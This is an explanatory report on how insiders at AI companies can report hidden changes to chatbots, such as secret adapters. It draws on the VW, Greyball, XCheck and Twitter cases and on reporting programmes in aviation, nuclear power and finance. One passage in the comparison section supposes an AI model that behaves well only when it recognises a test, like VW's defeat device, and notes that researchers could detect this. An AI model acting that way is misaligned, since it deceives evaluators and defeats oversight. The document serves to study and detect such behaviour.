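| Regulator or other authority | Usually the strongest, if the matter is within its powers | A week or more for a reply, months for an investigation | Orders, penalties and, for some authorities, preservation of records |
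| Independent lawyer | Confidential advice | Days | A safer report, sent to the right place; no power over the change itself |
| Support organisation such as AIWI | Uncertain if the employee shares confidential facts | Days | A lawyer, money or an expert opinion |
| Legislator | Depends on the country and the law; members of Congress qualify under some American statutes | Weeks for a letter, years for a law | Public questions, hearings and new rules |
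| Journalist | Little in the United States; conditional in the EU and Britain | Days to months, depending on how long checking takes | Pressure that can reverse a decision quickly |
| Open statement | Much the same as for a journalist, and no anonymity for a named author | Immediate | Attention, and sometimes new policies or laws |

An employee should normally consult a lawyer before making a formal report, whether inside or outside the company. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with specialist organisations and lawyers who work without charge. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask whether a server would ever need to load an adapter based on which companies a request names. The engineer should leave out the product and the real trigger, because AIWI is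 not a public authority and the law may not protect a disclosure to it.

Outside evaluators are not authorities either, even when the company has invited them in. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had invited to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni's work involved other companies, and the researchers said in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

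*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) presents the firings as evidence that AI companies can't police themselves. Koch and his two co-authors support AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. They report that Wang opened an executive's email by accident, because of a fault in OpenAI's systems, and disclosed this within minutes. Whatever the reason for the firings, an employee who finds a hidden change shouldn't mention it to an evaluator in passing. That conversation would be much safer with written permission from the company or a lawyer's advice that the law protects the disclosure.

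Legislators can draw attention to a problem, but a single member usually can't force a company to answer. Koch cites a member of Congress who said that OpenAI had refused to tell lawmakers about other incidents involving its AI agents. AIWI reports that Shane Jones, who worked at Microsoft, took his concerns about violent and sexualised pictures from the company's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the product.

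Publicity can work much faster than a report to a regulator. Online criticism led Anthropic to abandon the hidden Fable 5 safeguard in about two days, less time than most regulators allow themselves to acknowledge a report. Anonymous sources have also reached the public through journalists. AIWI counted 16 such cases at AI and technology companies between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, the press obtained a Meta document that permitted chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies.

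Anonymity with a journalist is easily lost, though. According to one of the cases AIWI collected, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with records of who had seen what. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts it collected, but any employer could run a similar search.

A *Transformer* writer who has worked with many whistleblowers says they usually go to the media only after raising the matter informally and then through an official channel. In all six of AIWI's named cases, the insider also tried internal channels first. AIWI credits each case with some change at the company, but it chose these cases from more than 70 and included only people whose stories had become public. The results for the insiders themselves were mixed. Lukasz Krupski won two legal cases after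 reporting safety problems at Tesla, received about £10,000 in compensation and remains unemployed.

### What open letters and resignations have achieved

In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, 13 signatories, seven of them publicly known, asked AI companies to change how they treat people who raise concerns. The letter did not expose a particular product or decision. Among other things, the signatories wanted companies to provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to accept public disclosure of risk-related confidential information if other channels had failed.

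Some of what the letter asked for has since happened. OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy that October, and California later required large developers to provide an anonymous channel for some safety staff. The letter probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because OpenAI was also facing a complaint to the SEC and bad press about its exit agreements. No major developer has adopted the letter's demand on public disclosure in its published policy.

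Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention to the danger itself. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported his statement that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague had publicly agreed. His resignation also gave him an audience of lawmakers. A month later, he told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

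David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* published on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

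Coxon and Robinson criticised safety in general, which a company can answer with a general assurance. A report of a hidden adapter is more specific, because the company either loaded the adapter for those requests or did not. Jack Poulson's case is closer to this. He spent about a month asking Google for clarification about Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, before he resigned and campaigned against it. Google dropped the project, and AIWI thinks his campaign contributed.

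Going public is a poor first choice for reporting a single hidden change. It exposes the employee to a legal dispute and gives the company time to remove the change before an authority has asked for the records. It is more useful when the facts are already public, or when there is no existing rule for an investigator to enforce. Even then, the company can use an old contract to silence the employee. Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company.

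### Reporting one hidden change

Suppose the engineer in California finds that an adapter softens the chatbot's criticism of a water company after an accident, and that the developer's sales page promises candid answers. Nothing suggests immediate danger or a plan by senior executives. The following order gives the company a fair chance to explain or correct the change without letting the company delay indefinitely. The waiting times are suggestions, and a lawyer may shorten them.

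| Step | How long to wait | Signs that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the feature's owner where users can learn about the change | Two working days | Nobody will say who owns it; the reply covers only the model's weights; somebody asks the engineer to keep the subject out of writing |
| Consult an independent lawyer | Before the formal report | The lawyer also acts for the company or has no experience of whistleblowing cases |
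| Send a formal report to Compliance or the company's hotline | Two working days for an acknowledgement, 30 days for a decision | The person who approved the adapter runs the inquiry; records disappear; the company calls it a business decision and ignores the sales page |
| Report to an authority, such as the FTC or the California Attorney General | Whatever period the lawyer advises | The authority declines the case or has no power over it |
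| Consider a legislator or journalist | No fixed period; only with legal advice | The account begins to identify colleagues or users, or would reveal how to get around a safeguard |

The 30-day period matches OpenAI's target for an update on misconduct. It is too long if an election is two weeks away, so the engineer could then ask for a decision within two days. Even two days is too long if a weapons filter has been disabled. If someone is deleting records, the lawyer may advise skipping the internal steps.

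Retaliation at any stage, such as sudden exclusion from meetings, is a reason to call the lawyer immediately. Silence from the FTC is harder to interpret, because the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential and may never tell the engineer whether it has opened one. If the company removes the adapter as soon as somebody asks about it, customers who relied on the earlier answers still won't know it was there, so the formal report should ask the company to tell them.

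A formal report can be short. This one leaves out the adapter's design, the code and the exact trigger:

> To the Compliance team, 10 March
>
> I am reporting a change to our chatbot that may be misleading customers. I consider it a safety concern and a possible violation of law and company policy. On 2 March, while fixing a fault assigned to me, I saw that our system handles some questions about one water company differently. In our routine tests, 60 per cent of answers about this company identified known faults in its accident report, compared with 80 per cent for comparable questions about other companies. Our sales page promised "candid answers about any company" on that date, and I found no notice of the change in the launch post, the help pages or the public changelog. I asked the product owner about this on 3 March and have had no reply. I don't know who approved the change or whether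 anyone intended this effect. It may be a fault or an unfinished experiment. If it is real, customers may be paying for something we don't provide, and residents may underestimate a risk to their drinking water. I have not copied any code or user conversations, but I can give the investigator the reference numbers of the relevant records. Please preserve those records even if the company withdraws the change, and keep my name from anyone who doesn't need it. Please confirm by 12 March who will investigate, and tell me by 9 April whether the company will remove the change or disclose it to users.

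The engineer's lawyer should check the wording and advise on keeping a dated copy. An anonymous version would leave out the assigned fault and the question to the product owner, since either could identify the writer. But anonymity can make a later retaliation claim harder to prove in the United States, where the employee usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report.

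If the company doesn't act, the engineer can send most of the same text to an authority. The engineer would add the product's name, a saved copy of the sales page and the date of the internal report, and offer the record numbers in case the authority wants to demand the documents itself.

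## Hidden software in cars, ride-hailing and social media

Before AI chatbots, Volkswagen, Uber, Facebook and Twitter all ran software that treated certain people or conditions differently without properly telling those affected. Insiders helped expose all four, by means ranging from giving documents to a newspaper to ignoring a script in a meeting with a regulator.

### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2006, Volkswagen (VW) was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs, would apply from 2007. Managers in engine development realised that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would want to buy. VW later admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that engineers working under those managers then wrote software to cheat the emissions test.

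The emissions test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed in place. The car follows a published driving pattern, called a drive cycle, which VW's software recognised. During a test, the car ran its emission controls properly and passed. On the road, it switched to a mode in which the controls were much less effective, and it sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxide. For larger engines, VW's subsidiary Audi reduced the dose of an exhaust-cleaning fluid during ordinary driving, which allowed a smaller fluid tank, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services.

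By 2012, parts were failing in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping these cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. To fix this, they made the detection more precise. Cars would now start in road mode, and the software would also check whether the steering wheel moved, since it stays still on a dynamometer. VW added this feature to existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

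VW sold about 585,000 of the affected cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015. It admitted to installing the software in about 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to GlobalSpec's *VW Pleads Guilty in Emission Scandal*.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the study. Two of the three vehicles tested were affected VW models, which emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The results, published in March 2014, showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory but did not show why.

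VW exploited that uncertainty for more than a year. When the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, asked increasingly detailed questions, VW employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. Regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB, under which staff would keep hiding the software. At the meeting, one employee disobeyed and explained that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. VW formally admitted using a defeat device, the legal term for such software, on 3 September.

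The employee spoke only when the regulators were already close to the answer. Even so, the regulators had spent 17 months taking measurements and asking questions without finding it, and they got it from this insider's short explanation.

### Why VW's engineers kept the secret

Several engineers objected, but only inside the company. In May 2006, one warned colleagues by email that the Audi software VW was borrowing from was "pure" test-cheating and absolutely could not go into the American cars in that form. That autumn, junior engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to a head of engine development, who decided to continue and told the people in the room, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers used a document to explain the software to two other senior managers, and both told them to destroy the document. Some employees objected again when VW wanted to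 add the steering-wheel check, but a senior manager approved it in April 2013.

The plea agreement suggests, but doesn't state, some reasons why nobody told a regulator for nine years. The engineers kept asking their superiors for a decision, and once they had one, they could tell themselves that somebody else was responsible. Many had also worked on the software, so reporting it would have meant confessing. On Davis's theory, the people who built the software had the strongest duty to speak, but they also had the most to lose. James Liang, an engineer who admitted helping to design the software from about 2006, faced up to five years in prison even after agreeing to cooperate, as PBS reported. Most of the engineering took place in Germany, and the EU did not adopt its Whistleblower Directive until 2019.

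When VW was about to confess, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check their files. Several engineers took this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees of VW and Audi deleted thousands of documents. VW later recovered many of them, but if an employee had kept a dated list of document titles and locations, it would have helped investigators see what was missing.

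In 2017, VW pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total of about $20 billion is roughly $34,000 per affected car in the United States. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

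Federal sentencing guidelines suggested a criminal fine of at least $17 billion. Prosecutors took off about 20 per cent for cooperation, although VW had not come forward voluntarily, and then credited $11 billion that it was already paying to car owners and an environmental fund. VW also accepted an independent monitor for three years, reorganised its whistleblower system and agreed to test cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had been used to catch it.

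### Greyball and the false app

When Uber started operating in a city without permission, inspectors would book rides to catch its drivers. The New York Times revealed on 3 March 2017 that Uber had been using a software tool called Greyball to identify and avoid these inspectors. Four current and former employees had described the tool to the newspaper and supplied documents, on condition of anonymity.

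According to the newspaper, Uber looked for people who kept opening the app near government offices, and for payment cards linked to institutions such as police credit unions, then tagged their accounts. A tagged official might see fake cars on the map, or no cars at all, while other people nearby could book rides as usual.

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), the company tagged 17 accounts, at least 16 of them belonging to government officials, and denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. One officer booked four rides from a concert hall on the evening of 5 December, and all four drivers cancelled.

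The city described those cancellations in court papers at the time. It may have suspected deliberate blocking, because its April 2015 rules banned ride-hailing companies from keeping officials off their apps. But it investigated Greyball only after the employees spoke to the newspaper, more than two years after the cancelled rides. An internal report might have achieved little, since Uber's general counsel had approved the tool.

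Uber responded five days after the article appeared. In *An update on “greyballing”*, Joe Sullivan (2017), then Uber's chief security officer, said the company also used the technology to test new features, prevent fraud and protect drivers from physical harm. He banned its use against local regulators but warned that fully enforcing the ban would take some time.

Uber confirmed to Portland that it had tagged officials there but refused to hand over the software or the instructions for using it, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017). The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017). In September, Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017) reported that Portland had imposed no fines or other penalties.

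Portland also checked for signs that Uber had kept evading inspections after April 2015, or that its rival Lyft, which nobody had accused of wrongdoing, had used similar software. Officers inspected some drivers by booking them through the app, where software could recognise the officer and send a better driver. They inspected others by walking up to cars waiting at the airport, where software could not do this. The bureau found no marked difference between the two groups, but acknowledged that this did not prove that nobody had used such software. AI evaluators could make a similar comparison by sending the same questions from their usual accounts and from accounts that the developer can't link to them.

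### Facebook's list of protected users

Facebook's cross-check programme, or XCheck, gave special treatment to politicians, celebrities and other prominent users. The Wall Street Journal described it in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had taken from the company. The public already knew that such a programme existed, as the R Street Institute's *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* notes, but not how large it was. The programme covered at least 5.8 million users, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook Fails To Provide Full, Transparent Information On Content Moderation* (2021). Posts that Facebook would otherwise have removed received billions of views.

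Facebook described XCheck as a second layer of review to prevent mistaken removals. That aim is reasonable, because wrongly deleting a public official's flood warning could do real harm, but it doesn't explain why Facebook withheld information from the Oversight Board it had set up to review its content decisions. Facebook didn't mention XCheck when it asked the Board to consider Donald Trump's suspension. The Board called this omission "not acceptable", according to Engadget's *Oversight Board slams Facebook’s lack of transparency in VIP moderation*.

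Later that September, Facebook announced in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it would ask the Board how to improve the programme. The Board took more than a year to reply. It concluded that XCheck put business concerns ahead of human rights, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was still running part of the programme in April 2024, when it renamed that part.

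Haugen's success is the best argument against the usual advice not to copy documents in bulk. Facebook could have dismissed a verbal account of millions of exempt users as an exaggeration, but it couldn't easily dismiss its own records. An engineer reporting one adapter has much less need to copy documents than Haugen did, because the programme she exposed covered millions of accounts.

### Twitter's multiplier for one account

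On 12 February 2023, Elon Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted about the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet received nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. Musk, Twitter's owner and chief executive, called in staff that night to find out why his had fewer. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relied on insiders and internal documents, reported that about 80 people worked on the problem after managers threatened to fire the engineers if they didn't fix it. By the next afternoon, the ranking software was multiplying the score of Musk's tweets by 1,000. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", although it applied only to Musk.

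Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* that he also threatened legal action against the employee he believed was the source. The journalists stood by their story and said his claim about the source was completely false.

Public data partly support the insiders. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, found that views of Musk's tweets were abnormally high from 13 to 16 February, while Biden's showed no such rise. The share of viewers who liked or replied to Musk's tweets didn't change. More interesting tweets should have raised that share, so the likely cause is a change in ranking. The comparison doesn't fully rule out Musk's explanation,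 because Musk posts far more replies than Biden did. It also can't confirm the factor of 1,000 or who ordered it.

Twitter published parts of its ranking code at the end of March 2023, as Robison (2023) reported in Fortune. The code included a flag for tweets written by Musk, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). The flag only identifies the tweets, so a company could use it to measure their reach or to increase it.

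Data gathered from outside a company are harder to interpret without an insider. Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, and a colleague found that views of Musk's posts rose 138 per cent after Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024. Views of other accounts' posts rose much less. But somebody tried to assassinate Trump that same day, and the figures alone can't distinguish a surge of public interest from a change in the algorithm.

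### How close the comparison with AI is

| Case | Trigger | Promise or law | What outsiders could detect | What insiders added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The official drive cycle, and later a motionless steering wheel | The Clean Air Act and VW's signed statements to regulators | High emissions on the road, but not the cause | Confirmation that the cars used different settings in tests |
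| Greyball | An account that Uber had linked to an official | Local permit rules, and the app's implied promise to show real cars | Cancelled rides, if they were among the officials Uber had tagged | The tool's existence, purpose and methods |
| XCheck | A place on Facebook's list | Facebook's public position that its rules applied to everyone | Individual cases of lenient treatment | The size of the list and the company's own records |
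| Twitter | Musk as the author | No clear law; Musk had criticised manipulation under the previous management | A sudden flood of Musk's tweets | The multiplier and the orders behind it |

In all four cases, outsiders could see at least some of the effects but needed insiders to explain the cause or the scale. The same is likely true of AI models. The technology also sometimes had legitimate uses. Greyball could protect a driver from a violent passenger, and American law lets carmakers reduce emission controls when necessary to protect the engine. So an adapter or a list of special accounts isn't by itself proof of misconduct.

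Outsiders can more easily find a hidden change that acts often. VW's software raised emissions in most ordinary driving, so a road test of three cars was enough to reveal the problem. Greyball affected 17 accounts in Portland, so a thousand other customers could have used the app without noticing anything. Anthropic expected its original Fable 5 safeguard to act only rarely, which made it more like Greyball. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be more like VW's cars, and researchers could look for it in much the same way, by comparing test results with ordinary use.

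The biggest difference between VW and an AI company is legal. A carmaker can't sell a car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it must describe and justify every device that changes how the emission controls work. When VW left its software out of the applications, it deceived the government, and any engineer who knew about the software could point to a specific limit that the cars exceeded.

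AI companies write their model specs voluntarily and can change them, and no American agency has to approve a chatbot before people use it. An engineer who finds that a model is less candid than the company promised in its spec usually can't point to a legal standard like the emissions limit. In that respect XCheck and Twitter's multiplier are closer precedents than VW, and their consequences were far milder. Facebook received advice from a board it had created, and Twitter lowered Musk's multiplier after users complained. Four famous cases can't prove that the law made the difference, but the insiders at Facebook and Twitter supplied much more detail than the VW employee did, and neither company paid a penalty close to VW's.

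AI answers are also harder to measure than exhaust gas. An instrument can show that a car emits 40 times the legal limit, while two careful people may disagree about whether an answer is evasive or just cautious. Comparing many matched answers can reveal a difference, but no official limit defines how large that difference may be.

The evidence against VW was also in hundreds of thousands of cars that other people owned. The company could delete emails, but it couldn't remove the software from every car without anyone noticing, and researchers could borrow a car and test it without VW's permission. A chatbot, by contrast, runs on the developer's servers, so once the developer withdraws a hidden adapter, nobody outside the company has an old copy to test.

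## Reporting programmes in aviation, nuclear power and finance

The insiders at Volkswagen, Uber, Facebook and Twitter each had to find their own way to report what they knew. American aviation, nuclear power and finance have permanent reporting programmes, each with a different incentive. A pilot can get limited immunity, an engineer at the nuclear regulator can get a written answer to an objection, and someone who exposes a financial fraud can get money.

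### Aviation and limited immunity

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the way into Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for one and asked NASA to run it, because NASA doesn't investigate or punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

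A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clarify details. They return the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, remove any other identifying details, and destroy the original report. If the report describes a hazard, they send an anonymous alert to an organisation that can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather.

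The proof of filing is valuable because of the immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

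NASA received 106,087 aviation safety reports in 2023. In June 2026 it received 11,992 and issued 35 alerts, roughly one for every 340 reports, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). It doesn't verify the reports and has no power to correct problems itself. According to an older article by the news organisation InvestigateWest, staff fully processed only 20 per cent of reports, and the programme's director complained that funding had been flat since 1997.

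The system's worst weakness is that the people who receive a warning can ignore it. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, concluded that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and did not act in time (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Homendy told Congress that pilots filed 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport through one programme between February 2020 and October 2024, and that NASA's system and several others held more (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026).

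Besides filing reports, local controllers proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route after a near miss in the same area in 2013. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why senior managers didn't adopt the idea. They also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on helicopter charts as "hotspots". The FAA refused, partly because it used that word for hazards on the ground.

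Voluntary reports also understated how often aircraft came close to each other. The 85 reports amount to about 18 a year, whereas radar data showed helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near collision. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

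### Nuclear workers and dissenting regulators

Workers at nuclear plants are protected from retaliation. Separately, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers its own staff a formal way to disagree.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects a plant worker or contractor who reports a safety concern to the employer or the NRC. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and the burden of proof is the same as under California's general law. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within a year, the worker can sue in federal court. The NRC can separately fine the plant's owner but can't reinstate the worker.

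The NRC also checks whether workers feel able to raise concerns, even when no one has lost a job. In a letter of 13 October 2026, it told the owner of a Michigan plant preparing to restart that supply chain and quality assurance employees were hesitant to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation (NRC, *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, 2026). The inspectors found no violations, and most other staff felt free to speak. But managers had already had signs of trouble from the plant's own records, and their response hadn't worked. The reluctance of quality assurance staff is especially worrying because their job is to find faults. An AI company would have a similar problem if its evaluators or release reviewers were afraid to write down what they found.

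Employees of the NRC itself have two ways to dissent. *Chillin’ at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) explains that staff assigned to review a draft can refuse to concur with it. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, which NRC (2015) defined as a "conscientious expression of a judgment" that differs from an established view or practice. Under the rules at the time, a small panel examined the opinion, and one member was normally chosen from names the dissenter had suggested. A senior manager then issued a written decision, which the dissenter could appeal.

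Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes considered in its licence. Peck argued that the licence therefore required the owner to prove that the equipment could withstand the shaking, or shut the reactors down. The agency had the same measurements but disagreed about what the licence required. It replied that the owner had already tested the design against a stronger earthquake from a different fault. It rejected Peck's opinion in 2014, and then his appeal.

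Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file about ten or fewer dissents a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The NRC's target for resolving a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, about six months, and it often took longer. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days. The NRC now ranks dissents by their importance for safety, checks whether it has already answered the same point, and frees reviewers from other work.

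A faster answer is more useful, especially if the disputed decision takes effect before the answer arrives. But the NRC had tried the new process only twice, both times on objections to drafts, which are usually quicker to resolve. Ranking dissents by importance also requires judging the point in dispute, since dissenters often believe their colleagues have underestimated a danger. The changes followed an executive order and a law that pushed the agency towards efficiency.

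Staff have also been afraid to use these programmes. Utility Dive reported that, in an older internal study, employees said they had been denied promotions for taking part. The NRC had blacked out parts of the version it released, and the complaints came from a leaked copy. Dissents can still be useful after managers reject them, because they leave a record. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the NRC asking for the non-concurrences its staff had filed, as part of an inquiry into the agency's rewriting of 47 regulations.

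### Awards from the SEC and the car-safety regulator

The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects, paid from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties. A person can send a tip anonymously if a lawyer submits it, but must reveal their identity to the SEC before being paid. The SEC posts a notice of each case that passes the $1 million threshold, and anyone who thinks their tip helped can apply for an award. SEC staff recommend an award or a denial, and the commissioners make the final decision.

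If the SEC collected $40 million from an AI developer that had deceived investors, the whistleblower's award would be between $4 million and $12 million. The SEC pays more to whistleblowers who provide important information, keep helping with the investigation or report inside the company, though it doesn't require internal reporting. It pays less to those who delayed unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. Someone who helped build a deceptive adapter could therefore still qualify for an award, whereas the FAA's immunity excludes deliberate violations.

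In the year to September 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275 others, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had delayed reporting and four because they had been involved in the misconduct. It received about 27,000 tips, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. One whistleblower who had substantially advanced an investigation received nothing because the SEC hadn't collected any money from the company.

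The total was far below the previous year's $255 million, according to *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), a summary by the law firm Outten & Golden. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* calls it the lowest since 2017 and adds that the SEC then rejected all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025. A few huge cases can dominate a year's total, so one low year proves little. The fund still held about $318 million at the end of September 2025, so a lack of money doesn't explain the drop.

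Congress copied this design for car safety in 2015. The first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in 2016 that the company was mishandling recalls of engines that could fail. Hyundai dismissed him that year, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties that included $81 million in cash, and in November 2021 the agency gave Kim the maximum award, 30 per cent of the cash, or just over $24 million. The agency could pay him only because it had the power to fine carmakers for slow recalls.

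### What the research can show

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent). In healthcare, where employees could often claim a share of money recovered for the government, they revealed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

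This comparison suggests that money matters but doesn't prove it, because healthcare differs from other industries in many ways. The study also covers only frauds that were discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. The estimate is based on the extra fraud that emerged after the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. Hidden changes to a chatbot could be discovered even less often, since they leave no accounts for a new auditor to examine.

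Better evidence that awards work comes from the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares parts of the United States where appeals court rulings had raised the financial incentive to sue with parts where they had not. Where the incentive rose, people filed more lawsuits, the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted worthless claims, those shares should have fallen. But the study concerns fraud with a measurable cost to the government, so it can't show that awards would work where the harm can't be measured in money.

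*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, 2020) tested a objection sometimes made to rewards, that payment undermines the moral reasons for speaking up. In a laboratory experiment, participants played the staff of a firm that could profit by harming the public. The researchers varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether others could express approval or disapproval of the person who reported. Rewards made reporting more likely and did not substantially weaken the other motives. Public judgement encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm, and discouraged it when the public didn't.

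A laboratory can't reproduce the risk of losing a career, so these effects may differ in size at a real company. The finding on public judgement is still relevant to AI. People can see the danger of a burning engine more easily than that of a steering vector that slants one answer in a thousand, so someone who reports the vector may have more reason to stay anonymous than Kim did.

The study of internal reports mentioned earlier, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, used data from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic uses for its anonymous channel. In an early summary of the results, they compared similar companies and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the use of internal reporting was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements. This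 is only a correlation, but it makes a large number of reports harder to treat as a sign of a bad company. A developer that boasts of receiving none may have frightened or uninformed staff.

Estimates of retaliation vary widely, mostly because researchers studied different groups of people. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, surveys employees in general. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (A. J. Brown and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 7,663 officials at 118 agencies. Dyck and his co-authors looked at employees who had exposed a major fraud under their own names.

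| Evidence | Share who said they had suffered for reporting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
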